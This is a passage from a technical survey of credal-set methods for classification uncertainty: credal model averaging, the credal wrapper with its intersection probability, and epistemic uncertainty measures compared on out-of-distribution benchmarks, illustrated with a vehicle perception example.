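The quantity $a_i$ measures how well the model accounts for the data and for the new object's value of feature $i$ when the model ignores that feature. The quantities $b_i$ and $b_i'$ measure the same thing when the model links the feature to the class, with the object in class 1 for $b_i$ and class 2 for $b_i'$. Each factor either only rises or only falls as $p_i$ increases, so its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range. The algorithm therefore has to evaluate only one extreme prior for each ordered pair of classes. If the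 ratio exceeds 1 under that prior, class 1 dominates class 2.

This procedure never computes an interval for each class. Corani and Mignatti do, by minimising and maximising the averaged prediction over the set of priors:

$$\underline{P}(c \mid x, D) = \min_{P(m) \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_m P(c \mid x, m, D)\, P(m \mid D),$$

where $m$ runs over the models and each prior $P(m)$ determines the posterior $P(m \mid D)$. The upper probability is the corresponding maximum. They also describe a stricter test, interval dominance, which discards a class only if its upper probability is below another class's lower probability.

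The two tests can disagree when there are more than two classes. Suppose one extreme posterior gives pedestrian, cyclist and debris the probabilities (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), another gives (0.35, 0.25, 0.40), and the remaining posteriors are mixtures of these. Pedestrian is more probable than cyclist under every posterior, so the dominance test drops cyclist and returns "pedestrian or debris". But the intervals for pedestrian (0.35 to 0.55) and cyclist (0.25 to 0.40) overlap, so interval dominance keeps all three classes. "Pedestrian or debris" might be a useful answer for a vehicle, which should avoid hitting either.

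A set of priors can also represent conflicting expert opinion. To predict where Alpine marmots dig their burrows, Corani and Mignatti asked three experts on the species how likely each terrain feature was to matter. For slope, one said 50%, another 70% to 95%, and the third 5% to 10%. The smallest interval that covers these answers runs from 5% to 95%. Its midpoint is 50%, which is also what an expert with no view either way would give, so a single prior at the midpoint would not show how much the three disagreed.

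### What the experiments with sets of priors found

Corani and Zaffalon tested their credal method on 31 standard data sets, mostly tables of medical, financial or biological measurements with 24 to 4,601 rows. Ordinary Bayesian averaging was right 86.2% of the time on average for test cases where the credal method returned one class, but only 54.7% where it returned several. This drop appeared in all 26 data sets in which the credal method returned more than one class for any test case.

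Credal model averaging returned a single class in about three quarters of cases. In data sets with at least three classes, when it returned several, they made up 35% of the classes on average and included the true class 90% of the time. It was most cautious on small data sets with many classes. For a collection of 339 tumours in 22 classes, it returned a single class only 19% of the time. Ordinary averaging was right on 83.4% of the tumours for which credal averaging returned a single class, and on 25.9% of the rest.

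Credal model averaging can find doubtful cases that a simple threshold on the averaged probability would miss. Corani and Zaffalon compared the two on a set of 1,000 German credit applications. The credal method returned both classes for every case with an averaged probability below 55%, but also for some cases above 80%. Ordinary averaging was clearly less accurate on these high-probability cases than on others with similar probabilities.

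Corani and Mignatti found a similar pattern in their marmot study. They divided an Alpine valley into 9,429 squares, 4.6% of which contained burrows, and averaged 64 logistic regression models, one for each subset of six terrain features. With the narrowest set of priors, predictions for between 2% and 8% of test squares depended on the prior. Ordinary averaging was right on about 60% of these squares and more than 90% of the others.

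A method can guarantee that its answer includes the true class by always returning every class, so evaluating it requires deciding how much credit an answer with several classes should earn. Corani and Mignatti discuss a score that divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of classes returned. Under this score, a doctor who diagnoses "healthy" or "ill" at random and a doctor who always answers "healthy or ill" both earn 0.5 on average. They argue that a cautious hospital should prefer the second doctor, whose results do not vary, so they gave a correct pair of classes 0.65 or 0.8 instead. With either value, the narrowest credal variant scored higher than ordinary averaging, and the gap shrank as the training set grew. On the doubtful squares, ordinary averaging was right about 60% of the time, so answering "burrow or no burrow" scores higher only if that answer earns more than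 about 0.6, and 0.65 is only slightly above that.

The test cases in these experiments came from the same data sets as the training cases, so none were OOD inputs. The method identifies predictions that depend on the prior, which is different from identifying unfamiliar inputs. Corani and Zaffalon point out that as the training set grows, all the priors lead to the same posterior, so the credal method turns into ordinary averaging. Suppose the two networks in the example see a mattress, and A again predicts 90% pedestrian and B 20%. With five times the original training data, the interval would be 89% to 90%, even if none of those data showed a mattress. Bayesian averaging also tends to concentrate on one model early. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) reports that it usually puts too much weight on the most probable model, and smooths the posterior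 probabilities of the models to counteract this.

### Putting an envelope around an ensemble

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025, the conference version of a 2024 preprint) presents a different method with a very similar name, designed for neural networks. It builds the credal set from the predictions of an ensemble, or of several samples from a Bayesian neural network, instead of varying the prior. The wrapper needs no additional training because it only processes outputs that the networks already produce.

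For each class, it records the smallest and the largest probability that any member gives:

$$L_k = \min_{n} p_{n,k}, \qquad U_k = \max_{n} p_{n,k}.$$

The credal set consists of all probability vectors whose entry for each class $k$ lies between $L_k$ and $U_k$. In the running example, the three members gave "pedestrian" 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, "cyclist" 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and "debris" 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, so the intervals are

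| | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cyclist | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Debris | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Arbitrary intervals need not contain any valid distribution. If three classes all had a lower bound of 0.5, no vector could satisfy the bounds and still add up to 1. This cannot happen with the wrapper, since every member's prediction lies within the bounds by construction and is therefore in the set. Adding up the inequality $L_k \le p_{n,k} \le U_k$ over all classes, for any member $n$, also gives

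$$\sum_k L_k \;\le\; \sum_k p_{n,k} = 1 \;\le\; \sum_k U_k .$$

The set is slightly larger than the set of mixtures that Levi's argument supports. For example, the vector (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) falls within all three intervals, but no mixture of the members equals it. Only the first member gives "cyclist" 0.6, so a mixture with that value must consist of the first member alone, which gives "pedestrian" 0.2.

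Wang and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical argument for using the set of mixtures, that it respects the full implications of the members' predictions, and describe their own version as more conservative. They reject the mixtures because of the computation involved, which they say includes finding the lower probability of all $2^C$ events for $C$ classes. That computation seems avoidable when the aim is only to find the highest entropy, because a computer could search over the mixture weights, and an ensemble of five has only five.

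### The intersection probability

A planner that needs one probability per class still needs a single distribution from the set. The midpoints of the intervals in the example are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.45, which add up to 1.2. The wrapper instead moves the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way up every interval:

$$p^*_k = L_k + \alpha\,(U_k - L_k).$$

The entries have to add up to 1, which determines the fraction:

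$$\sum_k L_k + \alpha \sum_k (U_k - L_k) = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{1 - \sum_k L_k}{\sum_k U_k - \sum_k L_k}.$$

The earlier inequality guarantees that $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so each class's probability stays inside its interval. If all members agree, the intervals have zero width and the formula is undefined, but the set then contains only one vector, so no choice is needed. The formula gives the intersection probability, which Cuzzolin proposed in earlier work. He justifies it by arguing that there is no reason to trust one class's interval more than another's.

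In the running example, $\alpha$ = (1 − 0.4)/1.6 = 0.375. The probabilities are 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.325 for a pedestrian, 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.2875 for a cyclist and 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.3875 for debris. The plain average was (0.333, 0.300, 0.367), so the change here is small and debris remains the top class.

Rescaling the lower or upper bounds to sum to 1 would not always work. If two members predict (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), both give the first class a probability of 0.5. Rescaling the lower bounds would raise that probability to 1, and rescaling the upper bounds would reduce it to about 0.33. The intersection probability keeps it at 0.5.

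Credal model averaging differs more from plain averaging when a minority of members disagrees. In an earlier example, four members gave an object the probabilities (0.95, 0.05, 0) and a fifth gave (0.1, 0, 0.9). Plain averaging gave debris 18%. The intervals are 0.1 to 0.95, 0 to 0.05 and 0 to 0.9, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and credal model averaging gives debris 45%. If the object is debris, the credal result is clearly better, although "pedestrian" remains the top class with 52.5%.

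### One bad member can stretch the set

The minority has this influence because the wrapper does not count how many members support each prediction. Adding a member can lower a minimum or raise a maximum, but never the reverse, so the set grows or stays the same.

Suppose that 99 members of an ensemble give the distant figure probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and that one faulty member is certain the figure is debris. The intervals become 0 to 0.5 for pedestrian, 0 to 0.5 for cyclist and 0 to 1 for debris. The fraction $\alpha$ is again 0.5, and the intersection probability is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). One network in a hundred has made debris the most probable class, while a plain average would give it a probability of 1%. A monitor that used the size of the set would also raise an alarm, even though the input is of a familiar kind.

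Wang and colleagues regard this caution as sensible, since conflicting extreme predictions indicate high epistemic uncertainty. To test it, they took ensembles of five and replaced one of the predictions for each image with full certainty in a single class. The wrapper's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 94.92%, compared with 90.42% for the mutual information score. Both figures were slightly higher than without the replacement, so exaggerated confidence did not hurt detection in this test. The result is weaker evidence about a network that is confidently wrong on ordinary pedestrians.

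Wang and colleagues concede that if a Bayesian neural network's predictions can fall anywhere, drawing more and more of them will eventually stretch the credal set until it contains every distribution, and the intersection probability will become uniform. More sampling would then increase the apparent epistemic uncertainty about the same input, although more training data can still shrink the set by bringing the predictions closer together. Wang and colleagues reply that people draw few samples in practice, and that even with 1,000 samples the wrapper detected house numbers better than the usual score, with an AUROC of 89.36% against 87.24%.

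### Merging classes to save time

The wrapper's epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions in the credal set. Finding these two entropies requires optimising over one variable per class, which becomes slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The class-merging approximation ranks the classes by intersection probability, keeps the top $J - 1$ and combines the rest into one class.

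The bounds for the merged class follow from the general rule for events. Its lower probability is the sum of the merged classes' lower bounds or 1 minus the sum of the kept classes' upper bounds, whichever is larger. In the running example with $J = 2$, the algorithm keeps debris and merges pedestrian and cyclist into "road user". The lower probability of "road user" is 0.3, the larger of 0.1 + 0.1 and 1 − 0.7. A similar calculation gives an upper probability of 0.8.

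The algorithm printed in the conference paper uses a different formula, which gives 0.2 to 0.7, the interval for debris itself. The formula appears to compute the bounds of the kept classes instead of the merged ones. If a kept class had an interval of 0.8 to 0.9, the printed formula would give the merged class the same interval, and no distribution could satisfy both. Many predictions on familiar images are that confident, so the experiments probably used the correct formula. Still, anyone who implements the method from the paper should check this step.

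On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, merging lowered AUROC only slightly and made the calculation much faster. With house numbers as the OOD images, AUROC was 80.55% without merging, 80.22% with $J = 20$ and 78.81% with $J = 10$. The calculation took 109, 11 and 7 milliseconds per image respectively on one processor, compared with 0.007 milliseconds for the usual entropy calculation.

Whether this is acceptable in a vehicle depends on the perception task. In another timing test, Wang and colleagues measured 5.9 milliseconds per prediction for 10 classes and 9.7 milliseconds for 20. At 5.9 milliseconds each, scoring 50 detected objects in a frame would take about 0.3 seconds. Semantic segmentation makes a prediction for every pixel. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels and 19 classes, so at the 20-class rate a single frame would take more than five hours. Wang and colleagues did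 not optimise their code and expect that doing so would make it much faster, but segmentation would require a speedup of several orders of magnitude.

### Results on image benchmarks

All the wrapper's published experiments use image classification, and none uses driving data. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues built ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks and averaged results over 15 runs. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The OOD images were house numbers from SVHN, small general photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, or images from ImageNet-O, a collection selected to fool networks trained on ImageNet.

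The table gives AUROC in percent for four scores. The first two measure epistemic uncertainty, and the last two measure total uncertainty, which the wrapper computes as the highest entropy in the credal set.

| Familiar vs OOD images | Mutual information | Wrapper, epistemic | Entropy of the average | Wrapper, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 89.58 | 93.77 | 94.80 | 95.44 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 | 88.78 | 88.80 | 89.30 |
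| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 73.83 | 80.22 | 78.53 | 80.71 |
| CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 | 81.00 | 80.75 | 81.46 |
| ImageNet vs ImageNet-O | 65.70 | 66.20 | 50.20 | 54.87 |

The wrapper's epistemic score beat mutual information on every pair, by 4.2 percentage points on the first and 0.5 on the last. But mutual information is a weak baseline on the CIFAR pairs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, plain entropy of the averaged prediction, which needs no credal set, scored 94.80%, a point above the wrapper's epistemic score. When both methods measure total uncertainty, the wrapper's advantage on that pair shrinks to 0.6 points. The advantage is clearer with CIFAR-100, where even the wrapper's epistemic score beat plain entropy by 1.7 points on SVHN.

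On ImageNet-O, entropy did no better than guessing, and the epistemic scores were much more useful. The wrapper added little to mutual information there, possibly because it relies on differences between ensemble members and these members were too similar. To save computation, Wang and colleagues started all of them from one pretrained network and trained each for only three more passes through the data at a very low learning rate, so the members probably stayed close to the same solution.

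Results for Bayesian networks also suggest that the wrapper depends on varied members. With a smaller ResNet-18 architecture, CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and five samples per image, AUROC on SVHN rose from 88.32% to 88.40% for one type of Bayesian network and from 88.62% to 88.71% for another. These changes are far smaller than the variation between runs. For a deep ensemble of the same size and architecture, AUROC rose from 87.40% to 88.63%. The gain also appeared with other architectures, such as a vision transformer, for which AUROC on the same task rose from 77.71% to 80.71%.

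Wang and colleagues argue that the wrapper can save computation because it needs fewer ensemble members. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the wrapper's epistemic score reached 93.50% with five members, while mutual information reached 91.31% with 25. Running 25 networks took almost five times as long as running five, so using the smaller ensemble would save far more time than the wrapper's own calculation takes. However, plain entropy scored 94.78% with five members and 95.80% with 25, so an engineer who already used entropy would gain nothing by switching to the wrapper's epistemic score with five members. The wrapper's total uncertainty scored 95.40% with five members, slightly below entropy with 25.

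A vehicle might not have room for even five networks. Wang and colleagues also tested ensemble distribution distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a Dirichlet distribution. With the older VGG16 architecture and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the single network reached 91.21%, compared with 91.96% for the wrapper around five networks and 89.74% for mutual information. With ResNet-18, it did slightly worse than mutual information, so the result may depend on the architecture.

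The intersection probability changed the confidence of the predictions more than their accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar effects, using the intersection probability instead of the average reduced the calibration error of a VGG16 ensemble from 0.314 to 0.200. On clean images, it increased the calibration error from 0.015 to 0.033.

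Both changes probably occur because the intersection probability tends to be less confident than the average when members disagree. This helps on corrupted images, where the average is much too confident. On clean images, the average's confidence was already close to correct, so lowering it made calibration worse. Accuracy was nearly the same for both methods, at about 93.5% on clean images and between 24% and 25% on corrupted ones. For a vehicle in heavy snow, the intersection probability might therefore provide a better calibrated confidence value, but it would not make the classifier much better at recognising a pedestrian.

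## How is a credal set turned into one uncertainty score?

A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, so it has to reduce the credal set to a single number. Researchers have proposed several scores, which can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Three common scores for epistemic uncertainty are the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, the generalised Hartley measure, and maximum mean imprecision. In the running example, the lowest and highest probabilities that three networks predicted for the unfamiliar object give intervals of 0.1 to 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.1 to 0.6 for cyclist and 0.2 to 0.7 for debris. The three scores for these intervals are 0.43, 0.83 and 0.60 respectively.

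### Upper and lower entropy

The upper entropy of a credal set $\mathcal{P}$ is the highest entropy of any distribution in it, and the lower entropy is the lowest:

$$\overline{H}(\mathcal{P}) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} H(p), \qquad \underline{H}(\mathcal{P}) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} H(p).$$

In the credal wrapper, these measure total and aleatoric uncertainty, and their difference measures epistemic uncertainty.

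In the running example, the uniform distribution fits inside all three intervals, so the upper entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. If the uniform distribution does not fit, a computer can look for a common level $t$. Every class gets probability $t$, or the nearest bound of its interval if $t$ lies outside it:

$$p_k = \min\{U_k, \max\{L_k, t\}\}.$$

The computer then adjusts $t$ until the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier case where four networks favoured "pedestrian" and one favoured "debris", the intervals were 0.1 to 0.95 for pedestrian, 0 to 0.05 for cyclist and 0 to 0.9 for debris. Cyclist reaches its upper limit of 0.05 and the other two classes share the remaining 0.95 equally, which gives (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) and an upper entropy of 1.24 bits.

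This rule works because entropy rises whenever a little probability moves from a more probable class to a less probable one. In the clipped solution, every class above the common level is at its lower bound and every class below it is at its upper bound, so no such move is possible. Maximising entropy is also a convex problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for the credal wrapper, so clipping should be considerably faster than their published timings.

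Minimising entropy is harder. Along any straight line through the set, entropy is lowest at one of the ends, so the minimum lies at a corner. At a corner of a set defined by intervals, every class except at most one sits at a bound. The running example has five corners:

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Debris | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.157 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.157 |
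| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.295 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.371 |

The lower entropy is 1.157 bits, and the difference is 1.585 − 1.157 = 0.43 bits. However, a search that starts near (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and only moves toward lower entropy will stop there, because entropy rises in every permitted direction, and the resulting difference will be 0.29 bits instead. With many classes, there are too many corners to check one by one. The problem is easier if the credal set consists only of mixtures of the networks' predictions, since every corner is then one of those predictions.

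### The generalised Hartley measure

In 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed $\log_2 n$ as a measure of uncertainty when all that is known is that the answer is one of $n$ possibilities. For "pedestrian or debris" this gives 1 bit. In 2000 Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral extended the measure to credal sets by dividing a total weight of 1 among groups of classes and taking the weighted average of Hartley's measure over the groups.

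The weight of a group $A$ is its belief mass $m(A)$, the part of its lower probability that its smaller subgroups do not already account for:

$$m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, \underline{P}(B), \qquad GH(\mathcal{P}) = \sum_{A} m(A) \log_2 |A|.$$

The lower probability of a group follows from the intervals by the same rule as for merged classes:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \max\Big(\sum_{k \in A} L_k,\; 1 - \sum_{k \notin A} U_k\Big).$$

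In the running example, the probability of cyclist is at most 0.6, so the probability of "pedestrian or debris" is at least 0.4. The separate lower bounds for pedestrian and debris add up to only 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is the belief mass of the pair.

| Group | Lower probability | Belief mass | $\log_2$ of group size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
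| Debris | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian or debris | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cyclist or debris | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0.4 | 1.585 | 0.634 |

The contributions add up to 0.83 bits.

Unlike the mutual information score, the belief masses can also identify which classes the networks disagree about. In the four-against-one case, "pedestrian or debris" has a mass of 0.85. Belief masses can be negative, though. If three networks each split their probability evenly between a different pair of three classes, every class's probability interval runs from 0 to 0.5. Each pair then has a mass of 0.5 and the set of all three classes has −0.5, so the score is 0.71 bits.

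The direct calculation goes through every group of classes and every subgroup within it. Each class can be in the subgroup, in the group only, or in neither, so $K$ classes require $3^K$ steps, which is 59,049 for ten classes and about 1.2 billion for the 19 Cityscapes classes. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes the measure as very difficult to apply with more than five or six classes, and uses upper and lower entropy instead. This limit seems too strict, because later experiments computed the measure for ten classes.

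### Maximum mean imprecision

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, proposed a score based on the gap between an event's upper and lower probability. Their general definition compares upper and lower expected values over a chosen family of functions. In the version that researchers use for classification, it reduces to the largest gap for any event:

$$MMI(\mathcal{P}) = \max_{A}\big[\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\big].$$

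The gaps for pedestrian, cyclist and debris are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. An event and its complement always have the same gap, so each pair of classes has the same gap as the remaining class, and maximum mean imprecision is 0.60. This is also the largest amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one distribution in the set into another.

An exact search over all events takes $2^K$ steps, but Chau and colleagues also derived an upper bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of classes. For sets defined by intervals, a simple upper bound is 1 minus the sum of the intervals' lower ends, because any two distributions in the set have at least that sum of probability in common. In the running example this gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is also the exact value.

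The table compares these scores with mutual information for four of the cases discussed so far.

| Predictions | Mutual information | Entropy difference | Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant figure, all networks agree on 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running example | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Four networks for pedestrian, one for debris | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
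| Three networks, each certain of a different class | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

All four scores are zero for the distant figure, as an epistemic score should be. Their scales differ, so a threshold chosen for one is meaningless for another. The entropy difference more than doubles from the second row to the third, while the Hartley measure barely changes.

### What the measures lack

In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) examined how well such measures suit prediction. They started from six properties in the earlier literature. A measure should have a fixed range, change continuously with the set, and never fall when the set grows (monotonicity). For a set with only one distribution, it should equal ordinary entropy. For a pair of variables, the uncertainty should not exceed the sum of the separate uncertainties, and should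 equal that sum if the variables are independent.

| Measure | Intended meaning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy | Total uncertainty | Has all six properties, but reaches its maximum as soon as the set contains the uniform distribution |
| Lower entropy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Can fall when the set grows |
| Upper minus lower entropy | Epistemic uncertainty | Has little theoretical justification, and depends on where the intervals lie |
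| Generalised Hartley | Epistemic uncertainty | Is zero for any single distribution, so it does not equal entropy there |
| Upper entropy minus Hartley | Aleatoric uncertainty | Inherits none of the good properties of the two measures it comes from |

The Hartley measure's weakness in this table is harmless, because someone who knows the exact distribution has no epistemic uncertainty. Upper entropy's weakness matters more, because the running example already has the maximum of 1.585 bits, and widening its intervals to 0 to 1 would not change its total uncertainty.

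The entropy difference depends on where the interval lies because entropy changes quickly near 0 and 1 and slowly around 0.5. Suppose a network has only the classes pedestrian and debris. If the probability of a pedestrian lies between 0.4 and 0.6, entropy ranges from 0.97 to 1 bit, a difference of 0.03. If it lies between 0 and 0.2, an equally wide interval, entropy ranges from 0 to 0.72 bits, a difference about 25 times larger. Hüllermeier and colleagues think the middle interval should score higher for prediction. The most probable class is in doubt there, whereas in the other interval it is always debris. With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the interval, which is 0.2 here. If the second interval were 0 to 0.15, both would be higher for the middle interval, but the entropy difference would still be lower for it.

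Their broader objection is to splitting total uncertainty into two parts that sum to it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes two such splits, both starting from upper entropy. One subtracts the Hartley measure to obtain aleatoric uncertainty, and the other subtracts lower entropy to obtain epistemic uncertainty. For the running example, the aleatoric part is 0.75 bits under the first split and 1.16 bits under the second. The 0.75 figure is hard to interpret, since no distribution in the set has an entropy below 1.157 bits.

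Both splits have a problem under complete ignorance. Total and epistemic uncertainty are then both at their maximum of $\log_2 K$, so aleatoric uncertainty must be zero. But someone who knows nothing about an object does not know that its class is free of randomness. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore interpret lower entropy as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. This also explains why lower entropy is not monotonic, since a larger set can include less random distributions, which lower the bound. They suggest that it may be better to abandon the additive split and report aleatoric uncertainty as an interval, which would run from 1.157 to 1.585 bits in the running example.

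On this view, the Hartley measure is an epistemic score for how imprecisely the class probabilities are known, while the entropy difference is one for how imprecisely the amount of randomness is known. A monitor for unfamiliar objects seems to need the Hartley measure.

### A measure based on prediction errors

For two classes, Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed a measure of their own. If the probability of one class lies between $a$ and $b$, then

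$$\underbrace{\min(1-a,\, b)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\min(a,\, 1-b)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(b-a)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total is the worst-case chance of error under whichever label makes that chance smaller. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the total is 0.6, of which 0.4 is aleatoric and 0.2 is epistemic. For the interval from 0 to 0.2, the total is 0.2, all of it epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty cannot exceed 0.5, but epistemic uncertainty can reach 1. Hüllermeier and colleagues admit that this difference is peculiar, but argue that someone who does not know the probabilities may also face randomness, whereas someone who faces randomness may know the probabilities exactly.

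They tested the measures on nine standard data sets, using random forests of 100 decision trees, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The task was selective prediction, in which a classifier rejects the cases it is least certain about and is judged on the rest. With a good score, accuracy rises steadily as the classifier rejects more cases. All the measures did well except the two obtained by subtraction (upper entropy minus Hartley, and upper minus lower entropy), which were visibly worse. The test did not include OOD inputs, so it supports the theoretical critique of these two measures only for finding errors on familiar data.

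### Later replies

With more than two classes, the obvious counterpart to the width of an interval is the volume of the credal set. According to *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2023), volume has many of the desired properties with two classes but not necessarily with more. For example, with three classes, if two networks predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), the credal set is a line segment with zero area, although the networks strongly disagree.

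*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a family of uncertainty measures for credal sets, each based on a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for wrong predictions that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The logarithmic penalty corresponds to entropy, and other penalties lead to other measures.

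González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, generalised the two-class measure using distances between distributions. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest lower probability of any class, which is again the worst-case chance of error under the safest label. In the running example, debris has the largest lower probability, 0.2, so the total is 0.8. Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, which is 0.3 here. Aleatoric uncertainty is an interval, here from 0.30 to 0.67, because the most probable class has a probability of 0.7 in some distributions and one third in the uniform one. Unlike in the two-class measure, the epistemic and aleatoric parts need not add up to the total.

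González-García and colleagues criticise maximum mean imprecision because it uses only lower and upper probabilities, so it may fail to distinguish different credal sets that share them. But they also prove that, with the distance they use for classification, their own epistemic score is exactly half of maximum mean imprecision. The two scores therefore rank all inputs identically, and the criticism has no practical effect in this case.

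The main gain is speed. If the set consists of mixtures of the networks' predictions, their method only compares the networks in pairs, so an ensemble of five needs ten comparisons. On 59 data sets with at most ten classes, they measured the average area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. Their epistemic score reached 86.8%, the Hartley measure 87.1% and the entropy difference 79.5%. Scoring a whole test set took 0.004 seconds on average with their method and about nine seconds with either of the others. On five data sets with more than ten classes, their score reached 89.8% and the entropy difference 84.5%; they reported no Hartley results. They acknowledge that their measures may be especially sensitive to a badly calibrated ensemble member, because they depend on the corners of the set.

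### Same predictions, six scores

Most comparisons between Bayesian and credal methods use differently trained networks, so a credal method might do better only because its network is better. Wang and colleagues removed this problem in their 2026 study of set-based and distribution-based representations. They took one model's predictions for an input and represented them in two ways. The distribution-based version is the list of predictions, all weighted equally. The set-based version is the credal set the credal wrapper builds from that list.

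They computed three scores for each version. For the credal set, these were the entropy difference, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. For the list of predictions, they were mutual information, label-wise variance and a Wasserstein score. Label-wise variance adds up how much each class's probability varies between the predictions, and equals 0.17 in the running example. The Wasserstein score is the average amount of probability that has to move to turn each prediction into the single distribution closest to all of them, and equals 0.33 in the same example. The published formula adds the distances instead of averaging them, which does not affect the ranking of inputs.

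The study covered variational Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and three kinds of more efficient ensemble, including BatchEnsemble. Deep ensembles had five members and the more efficient ones had four, while the Bayesian networks and dropout made ten passes per image. Wang and colleagues trained every model ten times in each setting and evaluated the scores on 14 benchmarks, eight for OOD detection and six for selective prediction.

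None of the benchmarks uses road scenes. The closest is SeaShip, a collection of ship photographs in six classes. Its OOD images are either ships from other collections (SeaShip-O) or the original photographs with added effects such as frost, fog, raindrops and noise (SeaShip-C). The remaining detection benchmarks pair CIFAR-10, house numbers from SVHN and small clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six types of model. The bottom row is the mean of the rows above it.

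| Familiar vs OOD images | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip vs SeaShip-O | 86.94 | 86.55 | 88.22 | 85.16 | **88.56** | 87.68 |
| SeaShip vs SeaShip-C | 82.50 | 83.00 | 85.12 | 79.29 | **85.61** | 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 76.57 | 76.94 | 81.74 | 77.97 | **83.03** | 80.38 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Fashion-MNIST | 86.39 | 84.66 | 87.31 | 87.44 | **88.01** | 86.30 |
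| Fashion-MNIST vs SVHN | 91.48 | 90.26 | 93.23 | 92.15 | **94.14** | 92.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs CIFAR-10 | 90.74 | 89.43 | 91.26 | **93.06** | 91.73 | 90.94 |
| SVHN vs Fashion-MNIST | 97.04 | 95.70 | 97.04 | 96.49 | **97.41** | 96.65 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 97.65 | 96.29 | 97.69 | 96.53 | **98.06** | 97.30 |
| Mean | 88.66 | 87.85 | 90.20 | 88.51 | **90.82** | 89.57 |

The Hartley measure came first on seven of the eight pairs. Comparing only the Hartley measure with mutual information makes credal sets look better by 2.2 percentage points on average, while comparing only the entropy difference with the Wasserstein score makes them look worse by 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that which representation is better depends on the score used with it. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg similarly separate the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them.

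The results also weaken the case for the credal wrapper as originally published. In the original experiments, the entropy difference beat mutual information on every pair of data sets. Here the same construction beat mutual information on only four of eight, and was worse on both ship benchmarks.

In Wang and colleagues' selective prediction tests, the Wasserstein score had the best balance of statistically significant wins and losses over the ten runs on all six benchmarks. But the practical differences were tiny, with the best and worst scores at most 0.7 points apart on any benchmark in the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. On CIFAR-10, this area was 98.23% for the Wasserstein score, 98.22% for Hartley and 97.64% for the entropy difference. All the scores rank the same predictions from models that are already accurate, so there is little room for improvement.

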